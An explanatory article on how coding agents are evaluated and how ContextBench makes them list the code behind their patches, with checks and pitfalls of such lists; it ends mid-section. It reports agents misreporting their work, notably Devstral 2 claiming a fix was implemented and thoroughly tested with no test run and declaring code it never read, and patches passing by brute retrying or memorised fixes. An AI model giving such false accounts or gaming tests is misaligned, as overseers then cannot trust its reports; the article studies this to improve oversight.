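# Making coding agents list the code behind their patches, and what such a list can show

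## Coding agents, their patches and what tests leave unseen

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) through repeated tool calls. A tool call is a command that the model writes as text, such as an instruction to search a file for a word or run a script. A program called the harness extracts the command, runs it and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes the command that submits its work. Developers give these agents bug reports and feature requests, and get back changes to the code.

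Those changes form a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove from the repository and the lines to insert. Programmers point to a place in the code by giving a file path and a line range, such as lines 413 to 512 of `requests/sessions.py`.

The harness also keeps a log of the commands the agent ran and the output it received. This log is separate from what the model writes about its own work, and the two can differ greatly. *ContextBench* (2026), a study of how coding agents find and use code, prints part of a run by Devstral 2, a model from the company Mistral. The model answered a bug report with one very long reply that held commands, remarks on their supposed results ("Great! The tests pass") and a closing summary. The harness was mini-SWE-agent, which, as *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains, requires exactly one block of commands per reply. It counted 107 and returned an error.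 In its next reply, the model submitted its work and stated that it had implemented and thoroughly tested the fix, although the harness had recorded no test output.

### One bug, from report to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints the steps of an ordinary, much less eventful run, in which an early coding agent makes a small repair. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.5% of the tasks in the paper's main test. Newer models do far better (*ContextBench* reports 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of tasks chosen for difficulty), but the loop is the same.

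The bug was in requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user reported that under Python 3.4 the line `method = builtin_str(method)` turned the binary value `b'GET'` into text that still contained the letter b and the quotation marks. No server recognises that method, so the request came back with a "404 Not Found" error. The report named the file and quoted the faulty line.

1. It searched for files called `sessions.py`. The harness returned two, and the agent chose the one in the source folder over a copy in the build folder.
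2. It opened that file. The harness displayed lines 1 to 100 of 671.
3. It searched the file for `builtin_str` and got two matches, on lines 16 and 428.
4. It jumped to line 428. The harness displayed lines 413 to 512.
5. It replaced line 428 with four lines: a comment, a check for binary values, a conversion of such values to plain text, and the original line again. The file grew to 674 lines.
6. It wrote a short script that sent a request with a binary method, ran it, and received the reply "200 OK". It deleted the script and submitted the patch.

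The patch passed the tests. The library's developers had instead solved the problem by calling an existing helper function, `to_native_string`. Yang and colleagues judged that the two versions behaved identically, but that the agent's patch was less maintainable because it duplicated code already in the library.

### How tests judge a patch

The verdict "passed" comes from a procedure that *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced and many later benchmarks follow. SWE-bench's tasks are old bugs with known repairs. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the builders took changes that the maintainers of popular open-source projects had accepted, kept those that answered a reported issue and also altered the project's tests, and ran the tests to confirm that some failed before the change and passed after it. The original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python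 projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) recounts that some of the tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, so OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter the tasks. The resulting subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

An agent being evaluated receives the issue text and the repository from before the fix. After the agent submits its patch, the evaluation service applies the patch and the developers' test changes to that old copy and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. The patch counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*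 (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and a run with no valid patch therefore all get the same mark.

Judging patches by tests is automatic and leaves agents free to solve a problem in their own way. The repair of the requests library looked unlike the developers' version but still passed. However, 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the bug is gone, while the other 40% have two or more.

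A failed test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing tests cannot prove it right, as *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and examined 100 agent patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Because the sample included only patches that the new tests caught, these figures do not give the share of all passing patches that are wrong. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

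### What a pass does not reveal

Better tests would narrow that gap, but they still wouldn't show what an agent did before submitting its patch, because a test runs only the patched code. If two agents submit the same patch, every possible test gives both the same result.

An agent can arrive at a passing patch in at least three ways, and one run can mix all three. First, the agent may have read the relevant code and worked out the repair from it. Second, the model may have reproduced a fix from its training data, since the tasks are public bugs with public repairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found that each model they examined could recall details of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before it had seen any repository file. Third, the agent may have tried one edit after another until the tests it could run stopped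 failing.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to measure how often agents pass the tests by a poor route. They took 1,136 passing runs of the agent OpenHands, with eight models on 47 tasks. For each task they merged several passing runs into a map of known solution routes. They then scored each run against a map built from other runs, giving credit for orderly progress from exploring to editing to checking. They labelled the 122 runs (10.7%) with low scores "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these the agent reached a working patch by brute repetition, and in another 41 it made a partial fix that passed because the tests did not cover the rest. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

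The 10.7% figure depends on where the researchers set the cut-off, and 15 of the 122 runs reached valid solutions by an unusual path. The score also measures how orderly a run was, which doesn't show whether the model knew the patch from training or how carefully it read the code. Still, the study establishes that runs with the same test result can differ widely in ways visible only in the logs.

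How an agent arrived at a patch may not matter to someone who only wants this one bug fixed, but it matters when a test score is used to predict how the agent will do on other code. A remembered fix doesn't help in a company's private repository, where no fix has been published. *ContextBench* similarly warns that agents may be unreliable in practice if they score well through trial and error or with patches that fit the particular tests.

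### Grounded patches and correct patches

A patch is correct if it fixes the reported problem and breaks nothing else, and tests give partial evidence of this. A patch is grounded if its content is based on code the agent inspected. Unlike correctness, which is a property of the code, groundedness depends on how the patch relates to the run that produced it.

A patch can be correct without being grounded. An agent given the bug report about the requests library could run just one command before submitting, replacing `builtin_str(method)` with `to_native_string(method)` throughout `sessions.py`. The patch would work, since the developers' repair used the same function and the file already imports it. But the agent would not have displayed any of the repository's code. It could have taken the file name and the faulty line from the report, and the helper function's name from the model's training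 data.

*ContextBench* describes the opposite case, a real run on an earlier bug in the same library. When a user set a header to "None" so that the library would leave it out, the library instead sent the word "None" to the server. An agent called Prometheus looked up the special dictionary class that stores headers and read lines 71 to 78, the methods for setting and getting an item. It did not read the method that creates a new dictionary. Its patch passed that method a stream of key-value pairs, which the method could not accept. Headers went missing, authentication broke, and 26 tests failed. The developers fixed the bug with a single line that filtered out the empty values after the merge. That line is now in the library's public history, as line 67 of the later copy of `sessions.py` that Yang and colleagues' agent opened. Published fixes get into training data through public code like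 this.

Prometheus arguably went wrong exactly where its patch stopped being grounded, in its use of the method it had not read, which shows that grounding comes in degrees. In a clearer case from the same study, an agent based its edit on code it had read, but the fix was still incomplete. Django, a framework for building websites, ignored a time zone setting when a project used several databases. The agent searched for a function that exists only in the code for MySQL databases, then read and repaired that code. The code for SQLite and Oracle needed repair too. The agent had seen both folders in a directory listing but never looked inside, although it had reproduced the bug on SQLite.

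### The context report and five questions about it

A context report is a list of file paths and line ranges that an agent must give before the harness accepts its patch. The list is supposed to name the code behind the patch, and its fixed format lets a program read it and compare it with other records. The version examined here comes from *ContextBench*, which researchers at Nanjing University and University College London published in February 2026.

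Such a list does not prove that a patch is grounded, because it can be sound in one respect and worthless in another. Suppose the agent in the first example had declared lines 413 to 512 of `requests/sessions.py`. That declaration would raise five questions, each of which has to be answered separately.

1. Is the list well formed? It must give a path and two line numbers in the required layout. "The lower half of the sessions file" would not do.
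2. Does it name real code? The file had 671 lines when the agent opened it. A range of 900 to 950 would have the right form and point at nothing.
3. Did the patch need that code? Line 428 holds the faulty conversion, so a repair has to deal with it. The same range also takes in separate functions further down the file, which have no bearing on the bug.
4. Did the agent open it? The log shows that the harness displayed lines 413 to 512. Before its edit the agent had opened nothing in `utils.py`, the file that defines `to_native_string`, so a report that listed that definition would have named real and relevant code that the agent had not looked at.
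5. Did it shape the patch? Line 21 of `sessions.py` imports `to_native_string`. The harness displayed that line when the agent first opened the file, and the agent wrote its own conversion anyway. Even line 428 is a hard case, because the user's report had already quoted it, and the agent might have made the same edit without opening the file.

A short program can check the list's format and whether the listed lines exist. Someone has to decide whether the patch needed those lines by judging what the task requires. The log of the run shows whether the agent opened them, but not whether they influenced the patch, because that depends on what the agent would have written if that code had been different or hidden.

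## How an agent is made to list the code behind its patch

A harness normally requires only a patch from an agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent ends its run with a command whose output begins with a fixed phrase, such as `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* explains that the harness then raises an exception, a signal that interrupts a program's normal flow. Some exceptions add an error message to the conversation and let the agent continue, for example after a badly formatted reply or a command that ran too long. Others end the run because the agent has submitted its work or reached its limit on cost or steps.

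More recent agents still finish this way. *NINJA* (2026), a paper on locating the code behind bug reports, includes submission instructions with the same phrase. The agent writes its changes to a patch file, checks that the file contains only the intended changes, and runs a command that outputs the phrase followed by the patch. These steps cover only the patch, so the *ContextBench* researchers added an exchange between the finish command and the end of the run to get a list of the code behind the changes.

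### The two-stage submission in mini-SWE-agent

The modified harness in *ContextBench* works as follows.

1. The agent issues the finish command, which prints the fixed phrase and then the patch.
2. The harness detects the phrase. Instead of accepting the patch, it raises an exception called `ContextRequested`.
3. The exception adds a request to the conversation. The request is a fixed template that sets out the format: each entry must have an absolute file path (one that starts at the root of the file system), a first line and a last line. It also tells the agent to leave out explanations, error messages, test code, test results, documentation and comments.
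4. The agent replies with a one-line introduction, a block of entries between `PATCH_CONTEXT` tags, and the finish command again.
5. The harness looks for the block with a regular expression, a pattern that describes how a piece of text must be laid out.
6. If the block has the right format, the harness confirms that it has recorded the list and accepts the patch.

The agent that repaired the requests library ran in a different harness, and nobody asked it for a list. If someone had, a block that covered everything it displayed from `sessions.py` before its edit would have looked like this (`/testbed` is the folder that holds the repository):

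```
<PATCH_CONTEXT>
File: /testbed/requests/sessions.py
Lines: 1-100

File: /testbed/requests/sessions.py
Lines: 413-512
</PATCH_CONTEXT>
```

The agent writes the list in the same reply as the second finish command, and mini-SWE-agent runs only one command per reply. An agent that follows the template therefore can't reopen a file to check a line number before listing it. It has to take the numbers from output already in the conversation or guess them. The harness's confirmation gives the list's length in characters but no feedback on the entries.

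### The same request in other agents

The researchers adapted this procedure to other agents. SWE-agent submits its work by calling a function, so its prompt requires it to write the block and then call that function in the same reply. Under the rules, the agent cannot skip this step.

OpenHands agents keep two lists, a running list and the final `PATCH_CONTEXT` block. For the running list, the agent must write a short `EXPLORE_CONTEXT` block before every command that prints source code, giving the path and lines it is about to read. Commands such as `ls`, `grep` and `git status` need no block, because the researchers class them as returning only information about files. That isn't quite right for `grep`, which normally prints the lines that match a search. In the requests example, the agent got line 428 as a search result before it opened the surrounding code. If it had edited that line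 then, a running list under these rules would have left it out.

Agentless produces a list of relevant code before it writes a patch. *Agentless* (2024) describes a fixed series of steps instead of a free loop of tool calls. The model picks out files, then classes and functions within them, and then the places to edit, which it names by line number, function or class. The program gives the model the code at those places, plus some lines before and after, and the model writes several candidate patches. *ContextBench* prints no prompt for getting a final list from Agentless. According to EuniAI's *Agent Trajectory Extractors*, part of the documentation for the benchmark's software, the software reads Agentless's context from the records of its localization and repair steps.

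An Agentless list therefore shows the snippets that the program gave the model for the repair, whether or not the model would have named them if asked. But the list still depends on the step it comes from. In one Django task described in *ContextBench*, Agentless first retrieved ten files, then focused on a few classes, and finally changed how `options.py` worked out the name of a database table, although the fault lay in a file it had never retrieved. A list from that run could contain the ten files, the few classes, or only the snippets around the edit.

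The source of Prometheus's lists is less clear. *Prometheus* (2025) describes a system of several agents that search a repository through a knowledge graph, a network representing the repository's files and the structure of their code. *ContextBench* includes Prometheus among the agents that had to give a list before submission, but prints no prompt for it. The documentation mentions only that the software extracts its context from "reasoning traces". *ContextBench*'s public repository has a folder for the agents' code, with entries for the other four agents but none for Prometheus. The model may have written the list on request, as in mini-SWE-agent, or a program may have collected it from intermediate steps, as in Agentless.

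### The wording of the request

*ContextBench* describes the request in several ways that do not mean the same thing. In the main text, the agent must declare the code that it "considers essential" for the patch. The mini-SWE-agent template opens with a request for the code the agent "used", but a few lines later the agent must list only sections that it "examined". SWE-agent's prompt calls for all files and line ranges "examined", and its rules add that these are files the agent "viewed or edited". The wording in OpenHands's prompt is again "used".

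Suppose an agent read 300 lines of code and judged that only 40 mattered, those of the faulty function and a helper that the patch calls. The agent could list all 300 lines or only the 40, and whether each list is truthful depends on how the instruction is worded.

| Wording | Where it appears | All 300 lines | Only the 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "essential" | Main text | False, because 260 lines did not matter | True |
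| "used" | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands | True if ruling code out counts as using it | True if it does not count |
| only sections "examined" | mini-SWE-agent | True | Arguably true, because "only" forbids extra lines but does not demand every line |
| all ranges "examined" | SWE-agent | True | False, because 260 lines are missing |

"Used" is the hardest of these to apply. The patch shows no sign of the 260 lines, but the agent may have found the fault partly by ruling them out, so a programmer could honestly say either that the agent used them or that it didn't.

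The choice greatly affects the scores, even though the agent's work is exactly the same either way. *ContextBench* measures recall, the share of the necessary lines that a list covers, and precision, the share of the listed lines that are necessary. Suppose annotators judged that the repair required 50 lines. The agent opened 45 of them, and 30 of those are among the 40 lines it considered important. The 300-line list would then have 90% recall and 15% precision, while the 40-line list would have 60% recall and 75% precision.

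The researchers also measure how much of the necessary code an agent opened but left out of its final list, and they interpret such omissions as a failure to retain what it had found. With the 40-line list, 15 of the 45 necessary lines that the agent opened would count as not retained. But the agent may have left them out only because it took "used" in the narrow sense.

The different wordings also complicate comparisons between agents. *ContextBench* ran all five with the same model, GPT-5, but SWE-agent's prompt calls for a broader list than OpenHands's, so some of the difference between their lists may come from the prompts rather than from how the agents search. The comparison between models is more reliable because all four ran in mini-SWE-agent, though each model could still resolve the conflict between "used" and "examined" differently.

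SWE-agent's phrase "viewed or edited" also covers code that an agent edited without ever displaying it, as in the one-command repair of `sessions.py`. The agent could truthfully list that file as edited, and a reader might take the entry as evidence that the agent had read it.

All these wordings are also based on the assumption that the patch came from code in the repository. The mini-SWE-agent template excludes tests, error messages and documentation, although an agent may learn from them what the code is supposed to do. There is also no place for the bug report or the model's training data. An agent that wrote a fix from memory would have no true entry to give, but the harness would still hold back its patch until it sent a correctly formatted block, which gives the agent a reason to name code that played no part in the fix.

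### When the agent writes the list

The model writes the final list after the patch, reconstructing it from the conversation so far, which contains both the code the harness displayed and the model's own edits. The edits alone are enough to produce a plausible list. For example, anyone who knows that a patch changes line 428 of `sessions.py` can list lines 413 to 512 of that file without having opened it.

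A list written at the end of a run contains whatever the model puts in it. The model may omit a file it read, either by mistake or as unimportant, or add one it never read. For such a list, *ContextBench* claims too much when it states that requiring a list before submission ensures that "all inspected source files and line ranges are consistently logged".

Late timing also makes the line numbers ambiguous. In the requests example, the agent replaced one line with four, so a function further down that began on line 500 would now begin on line 503. An agent that rereads the file after its edit sees the new numbers, and the mini-SWE-agent template does not specify which version to use. The benchmark's software compares lists with the repository as it was at the start of the task. EuniAI's *Evaluation Pipeline* describes retrieving that version and confirming that it matches the annotations.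 A three-line shift makes little difference to a range of a hundred lines, but a patch that adds a long function near the top of a file could make a correct entry point to unrelated code.

An `EXPLORE_CONTEXT` block avoids some of these problems. The agent writes it before reading the code, and often before it has any patch in mind, so it can't tailor the entry to the finished patch. The running list also keeps code that the agent read and then dismissed, which a final list of "essential" code would omit. However, each block comes before its command, so it records what the agent plans to read, and it will be wrong if the command fails or displays different lines. In the Devstral 2 reply with 107 commands, one block declares lines 1 to 100 of a Django file, but the command directly below it only searches for file names.

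The harness's log is better evidence of what an agent opened than the agent's own running list, since it holds the output itself. For mini-SWE-agent, EuniAI lists the commands that the software uses to work out which code the agent displayed. These include `cat`, `head` and `grep`, although the OpenHands rules do not include `grep`. (*ContextBench* uses the name `PATCH_CONTEXT` both for records of this kind and for the list that the agent writes at the end.) Where such a log exists, a running list by the agent adds little except a convenient format. The final list adds the agent's own selection from the code it opened, which a log cannot contain.

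The timing of the request could also affect the agent's work. A request that first arrives after the finish command cannot have changed how the agent explored the repository. An instruction to write a block before every read is present throughout the run, so it may change how much code the agent opens or how it divides up a file.

### Adding a role and a reason

A path and a line range don't show why the code matters. *VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a richer format for a related task in which agents wrote no patch. Each agent received a copy of a repository and one change to it, and had to decide whether the change introduced a security vulnerability. It then submitted a report with a verdict, an explanation of the cause and impact, and a list of evidence.

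Every entry in the list has five parts, which the researchers write as (*f*, *s*, *e*, *c*, *r*): the file, the start line, the end line, a category and a one-sentence reason. The category is the role that the code plays in the vulnerability. For scoring, the researchers sorted the agents' labels into four roles:

- core: the code that created the weakness
- sink: the place where the weakness can do damage
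- reachability: the route that an attacker's input takes to the weak code
- dependency: a definition, rule or setting in another part of the repository that the change relies on

The instructions are also stricter than those in *ContextBench*. Agents had to declare the code they considered necessary, cite only code they had inspected, and check the start and end of each range against output with line numbers. Under the first rule, the agent that opened 300 lines and found 40 important should list only those 40. The second rule forbids it from citing anything outside the 300.

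Giving each entry a role makes it a more specific claim, so it can be wrong in more ways. An agent may cite a relevant function but misunderstand what it does. Li and colleagues could detect such mistakes because annotators had labeled the necessary code using the same four roles. They found that agents often cited the right code under the wrong role.

A version for patches would need different roles, such as the faulty code, a function that the patch calls, or existing code that the patch imitates. In the requests example, an entry for line 428 might have the role "faulty code" and the reason "turns a binary method name into text that still includes the b and the quotation marks". A reader could check that reason against the code. With only the range 413 to 512, the reader would have to work out which of the hundred lines was relevant.

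The model writes the reason at the end of its work. The reason may describe the code correctly even if the model chose its answer before reading that code.

### What the researchers report about compliance

*ContextBench* reports that all four models consistently gave accurate lists in a format a program could check, apart from occasional lapses by Devstral 2. It reports something similar for all five agents. But Agentless's lists appear to come from the records of its own steps, so compliance cannot have meant the same thing for every agent.

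The paper gives no figure for how accurately the lists describe the agents' work, such as the share of declared lines that an agent had opened. The researchers conclude that their method makes the lists "both structured and semantically relevant". The format check supports "structured", and the comparison with the annotators' choices bears on "relevant", but a list can be both without accurately describing what the agent did. To measure that accuracy, the researchers would first have to decide whether a list should name everything the agent opened or only the code it relied on.

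## What a regular expression can verify

The modified mini-SWE-agent accepts a patch once a regular expression has found a correctly formatted list in the agent's reply. A regular expression is a pattern written as a short string of symbols. Letters and most punctuation marks stand for themselves. Other symbols stand for kinds of characters, such as `\d` for any digit and `\S` for any character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A plus sign means one or more of whatever comes just before it. The pattern `\d+-\d+` therefore matches `413-512`, `7-7` and `000-9`, but not `413 to 512`.

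### A pattern for the context report

*ContextBench* gives the layout that agents must follow and mentions a function that checks it with a regular expression, but does not print the expression. The two patterns below are illustrations based on the published layout, and the original expression may be stricter or looser.

```
Block:  <PATCH_CONTEXT>\n(.*?)\n</PATCH_CONTEXT>
Entry:  ^File: (/\S+)\nLines: (\d+)-(\d+)$
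```

The block pattern finds the list. `\n` matches a line break, and `.*?` matches any text, including line breaks, up to the nearest closing tag. Parentheses mark the part the program keeps. The program then runs the entry pattern on that part. In the entry pattern, `^` and `$` match the start and end of a line, and the three pairs of parentheses capture the path, the first line number and the last line number.

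Harnesses find an agent's commands in much the same way. In a discussion of a change to mini-SWE-agent by the contributor callmephilip, another developer posted a pattern with the same shape as the block pattern. It collects every command block in a reply, and the program continues only if it finds exactly one. Someone in the discussion also suggested using tags that rarely occur elsewhere, because a pattern can't distinguish a real command block from other text with the same markers. `PATCH_CONTEXT` is rare enough in ordinary code, but the request for the list contains a blank sample block between the same tags, so a program that searched the whole conversation instead of the agent's latest reply would find the sample first.

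### Six entries, right and wrong

The table shows what the entry pattern captures from six entries an agent might write. Most use the requests library from the earlier example.

| Entry | Captured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/testbed/requests/sessions.py`, lines 413-512 | Everything | The entry follows the layout |
| The same file, lines 512-413 | Everything | `\d+` accepts any digits, and the pattern does not compare the two numbers |
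| `/testbed/requests/old sessions.py`, lines 1-20 | Nothing | `\S` excludes the space in the file name |
| One `File:` line for `sessions.py`, then `Lines: 1-100` and `Lines: 413-512` | Only 1-100 | The second range has no `File:` line directly above it |
| The request's own example, copied back: `/testbed/src/core/handler.ext`, lines 34-56, and two more | All three entries | They follow the layout, although `.ext` is only a placeholder |
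| `/testbed/requests/method_names.py`, lines 10-40, a file that the agent invented | Everything | The pattern never looks in the repository |

Four of the six pass in full, and three of those four are wrong. An honest agent could have written either of the two that fail. With `.+` in place of `\S+`, the expression would match the file name with a space, but it would also match `/testbed/requests/sessions.py (the faulty function)`, and the program would treat the remark as part of the path.

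A program that only collects matches would read the entry with two ranges as a valid entry for lines 1 to 100 and drop the lines around the bug without reporting an error. If the agent had written `Lines: 1-100, 413-512` on one line, both ranges would be lost, because the pattern requires the line to end after the second number. To catch these errors, the program can delete every match from the block and check that only blank lines remain. If any other text remains, it can return the list to the agent with an error message.

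An empty block matches the block pattern. It also satisfies a rule such as "every entry must have the right form", because it has no entries that could break the rule. The program therefore has to require at least one entry. *ContextBench* does not specify whether its function checks individual entries or only looks for the block. If it only looks for the block, an agent could write "the lower half of the sessions file" between the tags and still submit its patch.

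### Checks that need the repository

A match shows only that the text has the right form. To check whether an entry refers to code that exists, a program needs a copy of the repository and must take three more steps.

1. It normalises the path, so that every file has only one name.
2. It confirms that the path leads to a file inside the repository.
3. It counts the file's lines and confirms that the first line number is at least 1, that the last is no smaller than the first, and that the last does not exceed the count.

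These steps catch all three wrong entries that passed the pattern. The invented file and the copied example fail the second step because the repository has no such files. The reversed range fails the third, as does the earlier example of lines 900 to 950 in the 671-line `sessions.py`.

For the first step, EuniAI recommends `os.path.normpath`, a standard Python function that removes redundant parts of a path. It shortens `/testbed/requests/../requests/sessions.py` to `/testbed/requests/sessions.py`. Without this step, a program would treat the two spellings as different files. The function processes only the text of the path, so it doesn't check whether the file exists. It also leaves `/testbed/` in place, while the paths in EuniAI's examples start inside the repository, as in `src/utils.py`. The program has to remove `/testbed/` before it can compare the agent's list with anything else.

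Lines in overlapping ranges can be counted twice. If an agent lists lines 413 to 512 and then lines 420 to 430 of the same file, it has named 100 different lines, but a program that adds up the entries counts 111. EuniAI merges the ranges first to avoid this. If a record gives no line range, the documentation suggests either counting the whole file or skipping the record. For `sessions.py`, that means counting either 671 lines or none, which is a good reason to require line numbers from the start.

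Even the line numbers can be ambiguous. EuniAI's *Parsers API*, the reference page for the software that reads these records, specifies that line ranges in the annotators' data include both end points, and its sample entry for an agent starts at 1. Sample ranges elsewhere in the documentation start at 0. A program that reads one convention as the other shifts every range by one line. This hardly affects a range of a hundred lines, but an agent that declared only the faulty line, 428, would be credited with an adjacent line instead.

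An entry that passes all these checks names code that exists, but that code may have nothing to do with the bug. Lines 1 to 10 of any file in the repository would pass.

### When an edit moves the lines

The third step compares a line range with a file, but an agent changes files when it repairs a bug. If a patch inserts 12 lines just before line 40, lines 1 to 39 keep their numbers, but a function at lines 100 to 150 moves to lines 112 to 162.

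An agent that reread the file after its edit would correctly declare 112-162. However, *ContextBench*'s software compares entries with the repository as it was before the patch. In that version, lines 112 to 162 contain only the last 39 of the function's 51 lines, followed by 12 lines from outside the function. The agent gets credit for 76% of the function although it named all of it. It would get no credit for a ten-line function that moved from 100-109 to 112-121, because the two ranges don't overlap.

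The range check catches few of these errors, because 112-162 is a valid range in both versions. When it does reject an entry, that entry may be truthful. If the agent that repaired the requests library had declared the end of its new `sessions.py`, up to line 674, a check against the original would have failed, because the original has only 671 lines. An entry for a file that the patch creates would also fail, because that file does not exist in the original.

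An entry with a line number therefore has a definite meaning only if it also names a version of the file. The published layout has no field for that, but one more line would be enough:

```
File: /testbed/requests/sessions.py
Version: before patch
Lines: 413-512
```

With this information, a program can convert the numbers itself. A patch in the usual format records where each change starts and how many lines it covers in the old and new file. For the repair of the requests library, that record would be `@@ -425,7 +425,10 @@`, which means that seven lines starting at line 425 (the faulty line and three on either side) became ten, so everything below the change moved down by three lines. According to EuniAI's documentation, the software for *ContextBench* already includes a function that reads the edited locations from a patch, though it is used there to score where an agent made its edits.

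Two versions of a file are not always enough, because an agent that edits the file four times may have read it in five states, and its list may mix line numbers from several of them. A more robust format would include the text of the first line in each range, so that a program could search for the code if the line number was wrong. *ContextBench*'s template rules this out by forbidding code snippets inside the block.

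### Devstral 2 and the 107 commands

The Devstral 2 run with 107 commands in one reply, which *ContextBench* prints as an example of anomalous behaviour, shows that a well-formed entry can mean very little. The task was to fix a Django bug that made the function `call_command` fail when a caller used a keyword argument to supply an option from a required group of mutually exclusive options (a set from which the user must choose exactly one).

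The model's long reply was 13,989 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and its input was 1,836 tokens. The reply declared lines 1 to 100 of `/testbed/django/core/management/base.py`. The command below that entry searched for files called `base.py`, kept those with "management" in their path and printed at most five names, so it could not have displayed any code.

Without waiting for the names, Devstral 2 wrote that it had found the issue. The harness ran none of the commands, but its error message referred the model to the submission instructions in case its work was complete. The model then replied in 136 tokens, naming `django/core/management/__init__.py` as the file it had fixed and issuing the finish command.

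Since no earlier command had changed the repository, the finish command would have output an empty patch. The printed record ends there, before any context report.

The declared entry would pass every check described so far. It has the right layout, Django has a file at that path, and the file is longer than 100 lines. The model gave a real path without looking at the repository, possibly from its training data. Counting the commands was more useful, because it stopped the long reply. But the short reply that followed gave an equally false account of the work, and the harness accepted it because it contained exactly one command in the correct format.

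*ContextBench* offers two possible explanations. Devstral 2 may have seen the benchmark's tasks or their solutions in training, or its training may have accustomed it to a different kind of harness. The paper tests neither explanation.

The paper reports accurate lists and "robust adherence" from all four models, with only occasional lapses by Devstral 2, but the appendix with the trace says that Devstral 2 "frequently" writes out a whole solution in one reply. The paper gives no count for either statement. Devstral 2 solved 40.2% of the tasks, and a run that submits an empty patch solves nothing, so at most about 60% of its runs can have ended with an empty patch, as this one did. The true share could be far smaller.

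The claim about the lists concerns the final block, and the trace stops before that block, so the trace does not directly contradict the claim. Devstral 2 may well have gone on to produce a correctly formatted block, which would have counted as adherence even though the model had not seen any of the repository's code in that run.

### Patterns on diffs and commands

Patterns can also give wrong results when a program applies them to a patch or a log, which people usually trust more than an agent's own list. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow engineering instructions such as "modify at most three files" or "reproduce the bug before fixing it". The benchmark has 358 tasks with a total of 2,836 requirements. For each task, a language model drew up a checklist and chose a fixed rule wherever one could determine whether the agent had met a requirement.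 The eight kinds of rule cover such things as changed paths, line counts, commands and patterns in the text. The researchers warn of several pitfalls in their instructions for this step.

In a raw patch, every added line starts with a plus sign, but the evaluation software removes these signs before it applies a rule to the added lines. A pattern that expects a plus sign at the start therefore never matches. Every agent then fails a rule that requires some text and passes a rule that forbids it, and when every agent passes, nobody has reason to suspect an error.

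A patch also records whole lines, even if only one word in a line is new. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a line that already contained `dict` gained the word `SuiteParameterDict`. The old line appears among the deletions and the new one among the additions, and both contain `dict`. Matching a pattern against the added lines alone cannot show whether the agent introduced `dict` or kept it. For such questions, Zhu and colleagues use a language model as judge.

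Rules about commands look for a piece of text anywhere in a command or in the name of a tool. A search for `pytest`, a program that runs tests, finds `python -m pytest tests/`, but it would also find `pip install pytest`, which only installs the program. Matching text in context reports can cause the same kind of error. The request in mini-SWE-agent excludes test code, so a developer might reject every path that contains "test". This would reject every entry, because the repository is in a folder called `/testbed`. Rejecting only paths with a folder named `test` would avoid that problem, but it would still reject `django/test/client.py`, which is part of Django's own source code.

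Tool names vary between harnesses, so a pattern written for `file_edit` will miss the same action logged as `Edit`. Logs may also cut off long output, so a pattern can miss text the agent received. A pattern can also match commands that never ran. EuniAI describes how the software for mini-SWE-agent extracts file views from the commands in an agent's messages. Software of this kind has to confirm that the harness ran each command, or it would count the 107 commands in Devstral 2's reply as reading.

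Zhu and colleagues also list what their rules cannot determine. A rule can establish that an agent ran a test command with the right options, but not that the tests were adequate. It can find a file path and a line number in the agent's closing report, but checking whether the report is complete and faithful requires comparing it with the log.

### The case for so limited a check

Since a pattern accepts invented files and rejects some genuine entries, a developer might prefer to have a person or a language model read the agent's account, but both take far longer. *ContextBench*'s annotators needed about 40 minutes on average to mark the relevant code for one task, or more than 750 hours for all 1,136 tasks. A program can check a list's form and look up its entries in a fraction of a second, so it can do this for every run of every agent.

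A pattern also gives the same answer each time it is run on the same text. Zhu and colleagues compared their language-model judge with the majority vote of five experienced engineers on 480 checklist items. The judge matched the vote on 89.4% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.69 for difficult items about the order or priority of actions, and only 0.86 even for items that a fixed rule could have decided. A rule may be badly written, as the traps above show, but it makes the same errors in every run, and a developer who finds an error can correct the rule and recompute all the results.

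The fixed format also helps researchers compare agents. Five agents with different tools and prompts produce five kinds of log, but one program can read all their lists if they share a layout. The lists are then comparable in form, although the instructions in the prompts still differ.

Repository checks could run at submission, while the harness still has the files. Whether the harness should show the agent the result depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a usable list will want the agent to correct a mistyped path. A researcher who wants to know how often agents invent entries would lose evidence through such corrections, because an agent that learns that `method_names.py` does not exist can replace it with a real file it has never read. The harness should therefore at least keep the agent's first list.

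The strongest argument for the format is that it makes an agent commit to claims specific enough to be refuted. An entry such as "Lines 413 to 512 of `sessions.py`, before the patch" can be refuted if the file is shorter, if the lines have nothing to do with the bug, or if the log shows that the agent never displayed them. Hardly any record could refute a statement as vague as "I reviewed the session code and fixed the conversion."

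## Whether the listed code is the code the patch needed

To find entries that name real but irrelevant code, a program must compare the context report with a list of the code the repair required. *ContextBench* calls this list the gold context. It is a set of code regions sufficient for fixing the bug and as compact as human annotators could make it.

### How annotators marked the needed code

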